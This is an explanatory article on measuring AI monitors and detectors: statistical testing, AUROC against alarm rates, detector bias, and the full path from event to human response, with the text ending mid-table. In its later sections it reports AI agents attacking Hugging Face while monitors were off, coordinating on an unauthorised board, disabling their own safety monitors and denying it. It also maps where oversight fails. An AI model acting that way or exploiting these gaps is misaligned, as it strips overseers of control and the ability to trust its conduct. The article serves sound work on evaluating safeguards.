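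The calibration and test sets have to be separate because a threshold chosen to suit one set of sessions partly fits chance features of that set. If the highest-scoring harmless session in the calibration set scores 0.83, a threshold of 0.84 produces no false alarms there, but another set may contain a harmless session that scores 0.90, which would trigger one.

Repeated testing can also make a monitor look better than it is. A monitor with a true sensitivity of 85% has a 22% chance of catching at least 45 of 50 test cases, a measured sensitivity of 90% or more. If a vendor tests five such monitors whose errors are unrelated and publishes the best result, the chance of reaching that figure rises to 71%. A monitor that is repaired after failing a test therefore needs new cases for the retest.

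The tester should also decide before the test what to do with runs that crash. In one of Gao's tests, 25 of 1,190 planned agent runs didn't finish, and Gao kept them on record without rerunning them. Crashes may be more common in difficult cases, so replacing them without reporting it could make a test easier.

### What 45 out of 50 shows

If the monitor catches 45 of 50 seeded sessions, its measured sensitivity is 90%, which is what the company requires, but another 50 sessions would probably give a different figure. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 45 out of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The monitor would catch 45 or more sessions only about one time in 40 if its true sensitivity were 78%, and 45 or fewer about as rarely if it were 97%.

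| Caught | Measured sensitivity | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many cases.

Many people calculate confidence intervals with a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a monitor catches 50 out of 50 cases, the approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the exact interval is from 93% to 100%.

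The same calculation shows that some published error rates are very imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Code monitor missed about nine of 52 real dangerous actions, or 17%, but the exact confidence interval for that miss rate is 8% to 30%.

Before the test, the company should decide whether "at least 90%" refers to the measured rate or to the lower end of the confidence interval. A monitor that catches 45 of the 50 cases it should flag has a measured rate of 90%, but the lower end of its interval is below 90%, so it passes only if the measured rate is the standard. Using the lower end is safer where a miss would be serious, but it requires a larger test.

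A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were included in the test. If the seeded sessions are too easy, testing on 10,000 of them will give a very narrow interval around the wrong error rate.

### How many cases without an error are enough

Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is 5%. It has a 95% chance of catching any one case, so its chance of catching n independent cases in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. For 59 cases that is 4.8%. A monitor that catches all 59 has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 5%. The general formula is

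n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α),

where α is the error rate to rule out and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 0.05. It works for false alarms as well as misses.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.04% | about 7,490 |
| 0.037% | about 8,100 |

These numbers are for the one-sided question of whether the error rate could be higher than the limit. The two-sided intervals in the previous table are slightly wider. For no errors in 59 cases, the upper end of the two-sided interval would be 6.1%.

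A test that allows no misses needs few sessions, but it fails many good monitors. A monitor with a true sensitivity of 95%, well above the 90% the company requires, would catch all 29 seeded sessions only 23% of the time. If the company instead used 167 sessions and allowed up to ten misses, the same monitor would pass 78% of the time, and passing would still let the company conclude with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 90%.

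The problem is worse for false alarms. The company's reviewers can cope with a false positive rate of about 0.04%. A monitor with that rate would raise three false alarms in 7,490 harmless sessions on average, and would pass the test, by raising none, only one time in 20. Even a monitor with half that rate, 0.02%, which is below the limit, would fail 78% of the time.

The company can solve this with a larger test that allows some false alarms. If it uses about 48,600 harmless sessions and allows up to 12 false alarms, a pass gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.04%, and a monitor with a true rate of 0.02% passes about four times in five. A company that would accept a true rate of 0.04% needs a different rule as well as a larger test, because no test can show that such a monitor's rate is below 0.04%. In 100,000 sessions, that monitor would raise about 40 false alarms, which gives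 a confidence interval from 0.029% to 0.054%. The company can then decide whether it would accept the upper figure. These large tests take little work, because the company has a million sessions a month and its reviewers need to read only the ones that set off the monitor.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If an employee's agent produces the same report every night, the company learns little more from 30 of those sessions than from one. Epoch AI's 495 human passages came from 99 authors, five from each, and Pangram flagged none of them. If the passages were independent, that would show a false positive rate below 0.6%. If the detector always treated an author's five passages alike, there would effectively be only 99 cases, and the result would show a rate below 3%. The right upper limit is probably somewhere between the two.

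### A high AUROC with few correct alarms

A monitor can rank cases well overall and still be useless at the false positive rate its operator can tolerate. Suppose a test has 100 bad cases and 100 harmless ones. Eight of the harmless cases get the highest scores, followed by all the bad cases and then the other 92 harmless ones. A randomly chosen bad case outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of the harmless cases misses every bad case.

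Gao found gaps of this kind even with thresholds locked before the test. The study used probes that read a language model's activations in four settings. They predicted whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model was about to refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in data it had just read, and whether an agent using a web browser would fail its task.

Gao set thresholds for false alarm limits of 5% and 10%, with a safety margin for small samples. If five of 100 harmless calibration cases score above the threshold, the true false alarm rate could easily be higher than 5%. To be 95% confident of staying under the 5% limit, Gao could let only one of 100 cases score above the threshold, or 11 of 372.

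| What the monitor predicts | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| A model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| The same, with a different probe | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
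| A web agent will fail | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Most rows show a monitor that combines a probe with predictions made from the text, but the probe with an AUROC of 0.922 was used alone. That AUROC is for single attempts, while the alarm results are for whole cases, each with up to ten attempts at the same task.

At the 5% limit, this probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction and raised no false alarms, because the threshold was higher than every score in the test. The exact confidence interval for its sensitivity is 0% to 9%, so a larger test would have been very unlikely to show that it detects these cases well.

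The probes were still useful in the first two settings. Adding one to the text-based predictions raised the share caught at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. But none of the monitors reached the 80% that Gao required at both limits.

A monitor can have a higher AUROC than another yet catch less and raise more false alarms. In the refusal setting, Gao trained a monitor specifically to do well at low false positive rates. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share caught at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. This was exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test results. A similar version for the 5% limit did worse, catching 57% instead of 72%.

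### Three reasons a threshold fails

The first problem is having too few cases. In the web-agent setting, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Even with the threshold set at the highest score among them, the true false positive rate could have been as high as 12%. The formula requires 29 cases for a limit of 10% and 59 for a limit of 5%, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Someone reporting this carelessly could have presented the lack of alarms as a false positive rate of zero.

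A second cause is that bad and harmless cases have overlapping scores. The refusal setting had plenty of calibration cases, but at the 5% false-alarm limit the probe caught only 75% of bad cases, even when Gao removed the safety margin. No threshold could both meet that limit and catch 80%. In the high-stakes setting, overlap and the small number of cases probably both contributed, because the safety margin for 69 cases kept actual false alarms well below the limits.

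Thresholds also fail when test traffic differs from calibration traffic. In the planted-instruction setting, thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% (14 of 75 cases) with the main probe alone and 20.0% (15 of 75) with the combined monitor. The exact confidence intervals for these rates start at 10.6% and 11.7%, both above 10%. If the calibration and test cases had been alike, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred only about one time in 570. Gao used different tasks in the two sets, as a fair test requires, and the harmless test cases evidently scored higher than the harmless calibration cases.

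The remedy for low sensitivity depends on the cause. If there were too few calibration cases, adding more helps. If scores overlap, the company needs a better monitor or a looser limit. If the traffic differs from the calibration cases, the company needs new cases from its actual traffic. It can't choose between these remedies if the report states only that "sensitivity was below 80%".

Gao acknowledges limits to these results. The first two settings used benchmarks whose earlier results were already known. The other two were planned in advance, but both used one layer of one fairly small model and both fell short of their minimum number of cases. The planted-instruction test had 38 of the 40 cases Gao had required. It covered one type of attack, and the web-agent test covered one business application. The text-based predictions in three settings came partly from a larger model, so the comparison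 doesn't show which method is better value. Gao didn't choose the four settings at random, so they can't show how often probes fail in general. They do show that a buyer can't infer alarm performance from an AUROC.

### Thirty-five texts and six detectors

The number of cases tested also affects how much weight an alarming result deserves. *Can We Trust AI Content Detection Tools for Critical Decision-Making?* (Wakjira, Tijani and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors and reported accuracies from 14.3% to 71.4%. It concluded that current detectors aren't reliable enough for enforcing academic integrity or making employment decisions.

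The results cover only 35 texts, 32 written by people and three by ChatGPT. The worst tool classified five of them correctly and the best classified 25. The exact 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 5% to 30% for the worst tool and 54% to 85% for the best.

A tool that never flagged anything would have been right about all 32 human texts and scored 91%, well above the best of the six.

The test is weakest on machine-written text. The highest sensitivity was 33.3%, or one text out of three, with a confidence interval of 1% to 91%. Wakjira and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for nonsense, bad grammar and a rewrite of a person's text, so none of the three was an ordinary AI essay.

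The false alarms are better evidence. ZeroGPT.com flagged 27 of the 32 human texts, including Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. The interval for that rate is 67% to 95%, which is high enough to reject the tool for formal prose. The test didn't include Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai, so the result isn't evidence about them.

### Results for each kind of case

An overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a company tests its monitor on 150 sessions seeded with unauthorised actions, 50 for each of three kinds.

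| Unauthorised action | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Changing data | 49 of 50 | 98% | 89% to nearly 100% |
| Sending data | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |
| All | 135 of 150 | 90% | 84% to 94% |

The measured overall rate meets the requirement, but a company that is mainly worried about leaks should not buy this monitor. If most real incidents involve sending data, its sensitivity in use will be much closer to 72%.

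A detector's error rate can depend heavily on the type of text. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a simple detector on Czech newspapers, magazines and books. It wrongly flagged 1.0% of new human texts from the same sources, but 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A university that relied on the first figure when checking theses could have wrongly accused most of its graduates.

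Many genres discourage unusual wording, so definitions, descriptions of methods and other standard passages can look statistically like machine-written text, according to guidance from CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre. This is a likely reason why formal texts are at risk of being wrongly flagged.

Error rates also depend on the length of the text. Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested were less accurate on passages under 50 words. According to The Decoder, Originality.ai and GPTZero wrongly flagged at most about 1% of longer human texts but did worse on very short ones. A school that checks one-paragraph answers therefore can't rely on error rates measured on full essays.

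Epoch AI's results show that the same threshold can affect genres differently. The misses in this table are AI texts that imitate a particular author.

| Originality.ai | Human texts wrongly flagged | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 16 of 165 (10%) | 5 of 99 (5%) |
| Blogs | 2 of 165 (1%) | 19 of 99 (19%) |
| Scientific writing | 1 of 165 (1%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

Fiction has the most false alarms and the fewest misses, much as it would if the detector used a lower threshold for fiction. The operator might get better results by setting a separate threshold for each genre. Pangram's misses also varied by genre. It missed 25 of 99 imitations of scientific writing but only one of 99 imitations of fiction.

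Gao found a similar concentration among agents. In the planted-instruction test, the text-based monitor wrongly flagged two cases (2.7%) at the 5% limit. Both were tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%. Two false alarms are too few to prove a fault, but they are a reason to test more Slack tasks.

Testers should choose the groups before they see the results. If a tester checks 20 independent groups and each check has a 5% chance of a false warning, there is a 64% chance of at least one false warning. If a tester notices a group only after seeing the results, that group needs a new test.

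Reliable rates for each kind of text also let an institution correct its totals. Suppose a newspaper runs a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% over 10,000 archived articles, and it flags 990. The estimated share of machine-written articles is

(share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate),

which is (9.9% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 10%. The newspaper can estimate that about 1,000 articles are machine-written without knowing which of the 990 flags are wrong. About 90 of them are, and the correction does nothing for the people who wrote those articles. Alexios Mantzarlis, who has tested Pangram, made the same distinction to the Reuters Institute. He thought the detector was probably solid for large collections but was very worried about its use in individual cases.

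### Writers whose first language isn't English

The best-known result on how error rates differ between groups is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones.

Their explanation was that many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does English written with a limited vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a further experiment that supports this. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified their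 wording.

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research relevant to medical students, reports a similar gap across six experiments. The median false positive rate was 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones.

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues objected in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025) that the 2023 study had only 179 essays. That is a small sample, but a gap between 61% and 5% is too large to be due to chance. A more serious weakness is that the two groups differed in age, task and topic as well as language, so the study can't show how much of the gap was due to language.

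Stowe's team tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, including 10,664 by students still learning English. They used regression to control for each essay's length and perplexity and for the student's gender, race and economic status. Most of the detectors gave learners' essays higher scores, but the effect was both statistically significant and substantial in only four. Two of those four ranked texts worse than chance in a separate test of accuracy, so they were unsuitable for such essays regardless of bias. The most accurate detector, Desklib, had an AUROC of 0.994, and its average scores for learners and other students were almost the same.

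The study also shows why splitting the results only one way may not be enough. Detectors were more likely to flag non-white learners than white learners, a difference that wouldn't show up in an average for all learners.

The gap between native and non-native writers may not exist in Czech. Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector, one of them commercial, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Their simple detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of essays by non-native writers and 6.2% of essays by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The non-native writers' Czech was harder for a language model to predict. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and it is easier to make mistakes in Czech grammar than in English. When Al Ali's team analysed the English essays from 2023 with a newer language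 model, they still found the original pattern.

Other research suggests that style explains part of the English result. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions corrected by professional editors, so the author and content stayed the same. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing cut the false positive rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. A second set of figures in the paper gives somewhat different changes for the same years, so the directions are more certain than the amounts. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

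The 13 detectors' false positive rates on the same unedited manuscripts ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Park and colleagues used each detector as its makers supplied it, without choosing a threshold for academic writing. A detector that flags everything may have a worthless score or just a badly placed threshold, and you can't tell which from the false positive rate alone.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that a gap in error rates between groups may partly reflect the conditions in which each group usually writes, such as a formal register or a rigid template. If so, a native speaker who fills in the same template faces a similar risk of being wrongly flagged. The cause makes little difference to a wrongly accused student, but it matters to a tester, who should compare groups doing the same task.

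According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap in false positive rates between groups of writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. A university could check that claim with essays its own students wrote before ChatGPT. It would have to test about 2,300 essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 2%.

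## Testing the whole path from event to response

A monitor can flag 90% of unauthorised actions in a test, while the system it is part of stops fewer than half of them. The test starts when a session reaches the monitor and ends when the monitor raises an alarm. In real use, a session may never reach the monitor, a later filter may discard the alarm, a reviewer may dismiss it, or staff may respond too late to stop the action. End-to-end sensitivity is the share of target events that lead to the right human or automatic response in time. It is usually lower than the monitor's own sensitivity, and often much lower.

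### From 100 events to 46

Suppose the invented company's agents take 100 unauthorised actions in a month. The monitor examines the sessions that contain 85 of them and flags 90% of those 85 actions. The company added an automatic filter to spare its reviewers obvious false alarms, and the filter keeps 80% of the correct alarms. Reviewers recognise 75% of the incidents they receive and escalate them to someone who can stop the agent.

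| Stage | Share that passes | Events left | Events lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 85% | 85 | 15 |
| Detection | 90% | 76.5 | 8.5 |
| Filters | 80% | 61.2 | 15.3 |
| Review and escalation | 75% | 45.9 | 15.3 |

Only 46 of the 100 events reach someone who can act. The detector loses fewer events than any other stage, so a perfect detector would raise the total only to 51. Reviewers who recognised every incident would raise it to 61. A company that tested only its detector would probably spend its money improving the detector.

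Escalating an incident doesn't stop it, so the true figure is lower still. If staff intervene in time in two-thirds of the escalated cases, end-to-end sensitivity is 31%. How much time they have depends on the event. They can restore a deleted folder from a backup the next day, but they can't recall a customer list that an agent has sent to a stranger.

Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the tester measures each one on events that got through the earlier stages. Suppose a monitor examines 60 obvious and 40 subtle unauthorised actions, and flags all the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, 80 in total. In a separate test on all 100 cases, reviewers recognise every obvious case and a quarter of the subtle ones, a rate of 70%. If they received only the 80 flagged cases, they would recognise all 60 obvious ones and 5 of the 20 subtle ones, which is 65 out of 80, or 81%.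 Multiplying the monitor's 80% by the 70% from the separate test would give 56 recognised cases instead of 65.

Here the mistake makes the system look worse than it is, but in other cases it can make the system look better. If reviewers get full transcripts during testing but short summaries written by a language model in daily use, the measured rate may be too high.

### Events that the monitor never examines

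Coverage is easy to overstate because companies usually measure the share of traffic monitored, while the calculation above uses the share of target events. The two shares are equal only if target events are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. If the company's monitor examines 85% of sessions but half of the unauthorised actions happen in the other 15%, only 50 of the 100 events reach the monitor and 27 reach someone who can act.

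Even a small gap in monitoring can matter a lot. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations where the monitors that read agents' chains of thought were not running. OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

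Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, have since estimated that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or more capable models was eligible for monitoring, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in October. The estimate describes the monitoring system as it was on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The reviewers also found gaps in the system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

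The estimate and OpenAI's earlier figure may describe different traffic, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but the difference shows why a coverage figure needs a stated denominator and date. An "eligible" session may also go unexamined if the monitor fails to process it. With the other rates from the invented company's example, 41 of 100 events would make it through every stage at 75% coverage, compared with 51 at 94%.

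A company can measure its own coverage by taking a list of sessions from a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as billing records or server logs, and counting how many the monitor gave a verdict on. It should also check that the transcripts the monitor reads are complete. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because containers (the isolated environments in which the agents ran) had reset or runs had ended early. A monitor that read every transcript would still have missed that activity.

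Running the best monitor on every covered session is expensive, so developers often use a cheaper one broadly and keep the stronger one for riskier activity. If 60% of covered events go to a monitor with 95% sensitivity and the rest go to one with 70% sensitivity, the overall sensitivity is 85%, but a vendor who demonstrates only the stronger monitor will show the buyer 95%.

Coverage also depends on uptime, the share of the time that monitoring is working. A monitor with 99% uptime is off for about seven hours a month. It misses one event in 100 if events are spread evenly, but may miss many more if it tends to fail during software changes, when agents may also have unusual permissions. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports several cases of OpenAI's agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Arab 48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي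 يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026) describes an incident on 3 October in which a monitor kept recording but its alerts no longer reached staff.

A status page would have shown that last monitor as running. A better check is to send a seeded session through the system every hour and confirm that the alarm arrives where a person would see it. The company then learns of a break within about an hour, whether the fault is in the monitor, the network or the messaging system.

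### Filters between the alarm and the reviewer

A filter can help reviewers see more incidents when there are too many alarms to read. Suppose the invented company's monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 85% coverage, it raises about 77 correct alarms and 850 false ones a month, but the reviewers can read only 500. If they read 500 at random, they will see about 41 of the correct ones. A filter that discards 90% of the false alarms and 20% of the correct ones leaves 85 false and 61 correct. The reviewers can read all of these, so they see 20 more incidents than they would without the filter, even though it discards 15 correct alarms.

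The company will notice the shorter queue at once, but it can't see those 15 in its queue. Someone who adjusts the filter to cut the workload further will be thanked immediately and see no sign of the extra misses. The safest practice is to rerun a fixed set of correct alarms through the filter after every change. Anthropic occasionally updates its filters without evaluating the effect on recall, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

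At Anthropic, automatic filtering and summarising reduce the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week to the 50 or so that people review. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 were serious incidents. A random weekly sample of 50 would include one of them about every two years, so whether reviewers see serious incidents depends almost entirely on how well the filtering works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

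### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

GovAI examined this problem in its 2026 study of offline monitoring, in which a monitor reads transcripts after an agent has acted and people review whatever it flags. As far as GovAI knew, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about their offline monitoring. GovAI concluded that what they published isn't enough for outsiders to judge how effective either system is overall.

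Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that testers write to contain harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts pass the filters and reach a person. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* puts the reported flag rates above 80%. If the monitors flag 80%, the filters keep 80% and reviewers escalate 75%, then 48% of attacks in monitored traffic reach someone who can act. If the filters keep only 30%, the figure drops to 18%, but the flag rate that Anthropic publishes would be the same.

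OpenAI's evidence is that its monitor flagged every incident employees reported. This is evidence about the monitor, but not about whether reviewers acted on its flags.

GovAI made five recommendations. The right-hand column shows how far information that the companies have made public meets each of them.

| GovAI's recommendation | What is public |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that monitors examine, for each type of deployment | OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored; Anthropic's near-complete coverage of its most-used internal platform |
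| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Anthropic's flagging rate, which leaves out the filters |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No test of the reviewers |
| Report the delay between an attack and its detection | Timings for individual incidents, and Anthropic's usual review time |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Hard to judge without seeing the attacks |

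The recommended figures would let an outsider repeat the calculation for the invented company. Its monitor examines 85% of events, 72% of the attacks in monitored traffic reach review (90% × 80%), and reviewers escalate 75% of those, which again gives 46%. The first figure is the weak point because GovAI asks for the share of outputs monitored, while the calculation needs the share of events. Reporting coverage separately for each type of deployment helps, since readers can at least see whether the gaps are in risky deployments.

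If these figures included a low coverage rate for one type of deployment, publishing them would reveal to a badly intentioned employee where to work unobserved. A company could reasonably give the detailed breakdown to an independent reviewer and publish only the total, but this risk doesn't justify leaving the later stages untested. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

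### How long the response takes

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. In an incident it cites, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes. Staff might have spent the two and a half hours working out what had happened, finding someone with the authority to stop the run, or stopping it safely, and each of these delays would need a different fix.

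Other reviews take much longer. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. This is fast enough to discover a model's bad habit and retrain it, but too slow to stop an agent that is deleting files now. A company that wants to stop such an agent needs a monitor that holds the command until a person or another program decides whether to allow it.

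The Hugging Face attack shows what can happen when the normal route fails. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage give the dates.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
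|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents had probably carried it out |

OpenAI connected the attack to its agents nine days after the attack began, a week after it ended, and four days after the victim announced it. By then OpenAI could investigate and contain the agents but not prevent the break-in.

An average of the monitor's detection times would leave this incident out, because the monitors that could have flagged it were not running there. Any average delay calculated from alarms has the same problem. If the invented company's staff deal with 46 events in an average of 20 minutes and never learn of the other 54, the average excludes those 54. A better measure is the share of all seeded events that staff stop within a set time, such as an hour, with undetected events counted as failures.

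Delays also depend on how many alarms arrive together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. Clearing them at that pace would take 100 weeks. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but the company won't know how much faster until they try.

A small but steady excess of alarms is also a problem. If the invented company's reviewers can read 500 alarms a month and 600 arrive, the queue grows by 100 every month. After a year it contains 1,200 alarms, and a new one waits more than two months. The monitor's sensitivity hasn't changed, but reviewers now read its alarms too late to stop anything. If they read the newest alarms first, they could still respond quickly to some, but they would never read others.

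### How people respond to alarms

The reviewers' 75% in the example may be too high. In an experiment from Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, people read transcripts of agents that sometimes pursued a hidden harmful task alongside a legitimate one. The readers spent an average of 103 minutes per transcript and achieved an AUROC of only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

The invented company's reviewers have an easier job, because an alarm can point them to one command and they need only find out whether the user allowed it. But at 103 minutes each, 500 alarms a month would take about 860 hours, or nearly six people working full time, so a team of two would have to skim.

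Reviewers can trust the software too much. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agent's influence. Still, the result is a warning for systems in which reviewers read a language model's summary instead of the transcript. If the summary describes a deletion as routine tidying, the reviewer may never look at what the agent deleted.

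The other mistake is to stop taking alarms seriously because so many are false. Of the 500 alarms the company's reviewers could read in a month, at most 90 or so would be correct. A reviewer who dismissed all 500 without reading them would be right 82% of the time, and no one would complain about interrupted work. A spot check of that reviewer's decisions might not expose this quickly, because most would be correct.

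Tired reviewers and poor ones need different remedies, and seeded alarms can help tell them apart. If a reviewer recognises 90% of seeded incidents in the first hour of a shift and 60% in the last, shorter shifts or fewer alarms should help. If the rate is 60% throughout, the reviewer probably needs better training or more information about each case. Testers should also include harmless cases that trigger alarms, because someone who escalates everything will catch every seeded incident.

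Radiologists face a similar choice when they use AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. Fang and colleagues point out that false warnings can add to a radiologist's mental load and reduce trust in the system, but that radiologists who accept the AI's answers too readily can miss its mistakes. In their analysis of nearly 3,000 scans, false warnings often outweighed the benefits where bleeds were rare and the AI had reported none.

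A warning can do harm if it leads a radiologist to change a correct report. Suppose the AI reports "no bleed" on 1,000 scans, and the monitor warns about 80% of the wrong reports and 10% of the correct ones. The radiologist corrects every error that comes with a warning but also wrongly changes 5% of the correct reports that come with one.

| | Bleeds rare | Bleeds common |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports before any warning | 5 | 50 |
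| Errors that the radiologist corrects | 4 | 40 |
| False warnings | about 100 | 95 |
| Correct reports that the radiologist spoils | 5 | about 5 |
| Wrong reports at the end | 6 | about 15 |

The warnings remove more than two-thirds of the errors where bleeds are common, but where bleeds are rare, the same monitor and radiologist produce slightly more errors than the AI alone. The comparison also leaves out the time spent on about 100 false warnings.

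The results also depend on how the radiologist behaves. The monitor would help in both columns if false warnings never changed a correct report, and in neither if the radiologist had begun to ignore warnings. Fang's team found that the monitor's own mistakes typically involved scans that are also hard for people, such as those with very faint bleeds. A radiologist's second opinion is therefore least reliable in some of the cases where it is most needed, so a hospital should measure the two together instead of assuming that one will make up for the other.

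### Running an end-to-end test

The most direct way to measure end-to-end sensitivity is to seed test events at the start and count how many get the right response at the end. Other fields do this routinely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays to measure how often the screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the test organisers know.

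AI companies have done this only for part of the path. Apollo Research, the organisation behind that report, seeded failures into real agent transcripts to test monitoring products from Anthropic and OpenAI. It knows of no published test of the human review that follows such monitoring.

For the invented company, a tester would run an agent on the platform that employees use and have it delete or send dummy data without permission. Feeding a prepared transcript straight into the monitor would skip the coverage stage. The tester should run cases on different platforms, including at night and on weekends, and record when each case passes each stage. The tester should also run some cases in a burst to see whether the reviewers can keep up.

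Somebody outside the review team has to know which cases are seeded, so that staff don't shut down a real service because of a test. That person should step in as late as possible. A test that ends when a reviewer clicks "escalate" won't show that the on-call engineer's phone number is out of date. If the tool blocks commands automatically, the tester should check whether the dummy data survived, because an agent can sometimes get the same result with a different command.

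Reviewers will probably do better than usual if they suspect a test, and AI models may too. The company can tell reviewers that seeded cases exist without saying when they will come, and make the cases look as ordinary as possible. Even so, it should expect everyday performance to be somewhat worse than the test result.

A test of the whole path needs more cases than a test of the detector, because fewer remain at each stage. If 61 of 100 seeded events reach the reviewers, and they escalate 46 to someone who can act, the exact 95% interval is 36% to 56% for the whole path and 63% to 86% for the reviewers. In this example, 100 seeded events are enough to show that the system falls far short of 90%, but perhaps not whether the filters or the reviewers are the weaker stage.

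The company's requirement also needs a target for the whole path from event to response. At present, it covers only the monitor, which must flag 90% of unauthorised actions. If the monitor just meets that requirement, its alarms can lead to a response to at most 90% of those actions. To stop 80 out of 100, the other stages together must pass at least 89% of what the monitor could catch or has caught. If coverage, filters, review and timely action all perform equally well, each must pass about 97%.

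## Retesting when the model, the traffic or the tool changes

Even the results of an end-to-end test apply only to the system as it was when tested. A year later the invented company may have moved its agents to a newer model, its staff may be giving them longer jobs, and the vendor may have replaced the monitor. These changes can make the measured error rates wrong. Reviewers will see any extra false alarms in their queue, but the company may not notice extra misses, because they never reach the queue.

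| Change | What it mainly disturbs | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the watched model | Sensitivity, especially if the monitor reads reasoning or activations | Often nothing |
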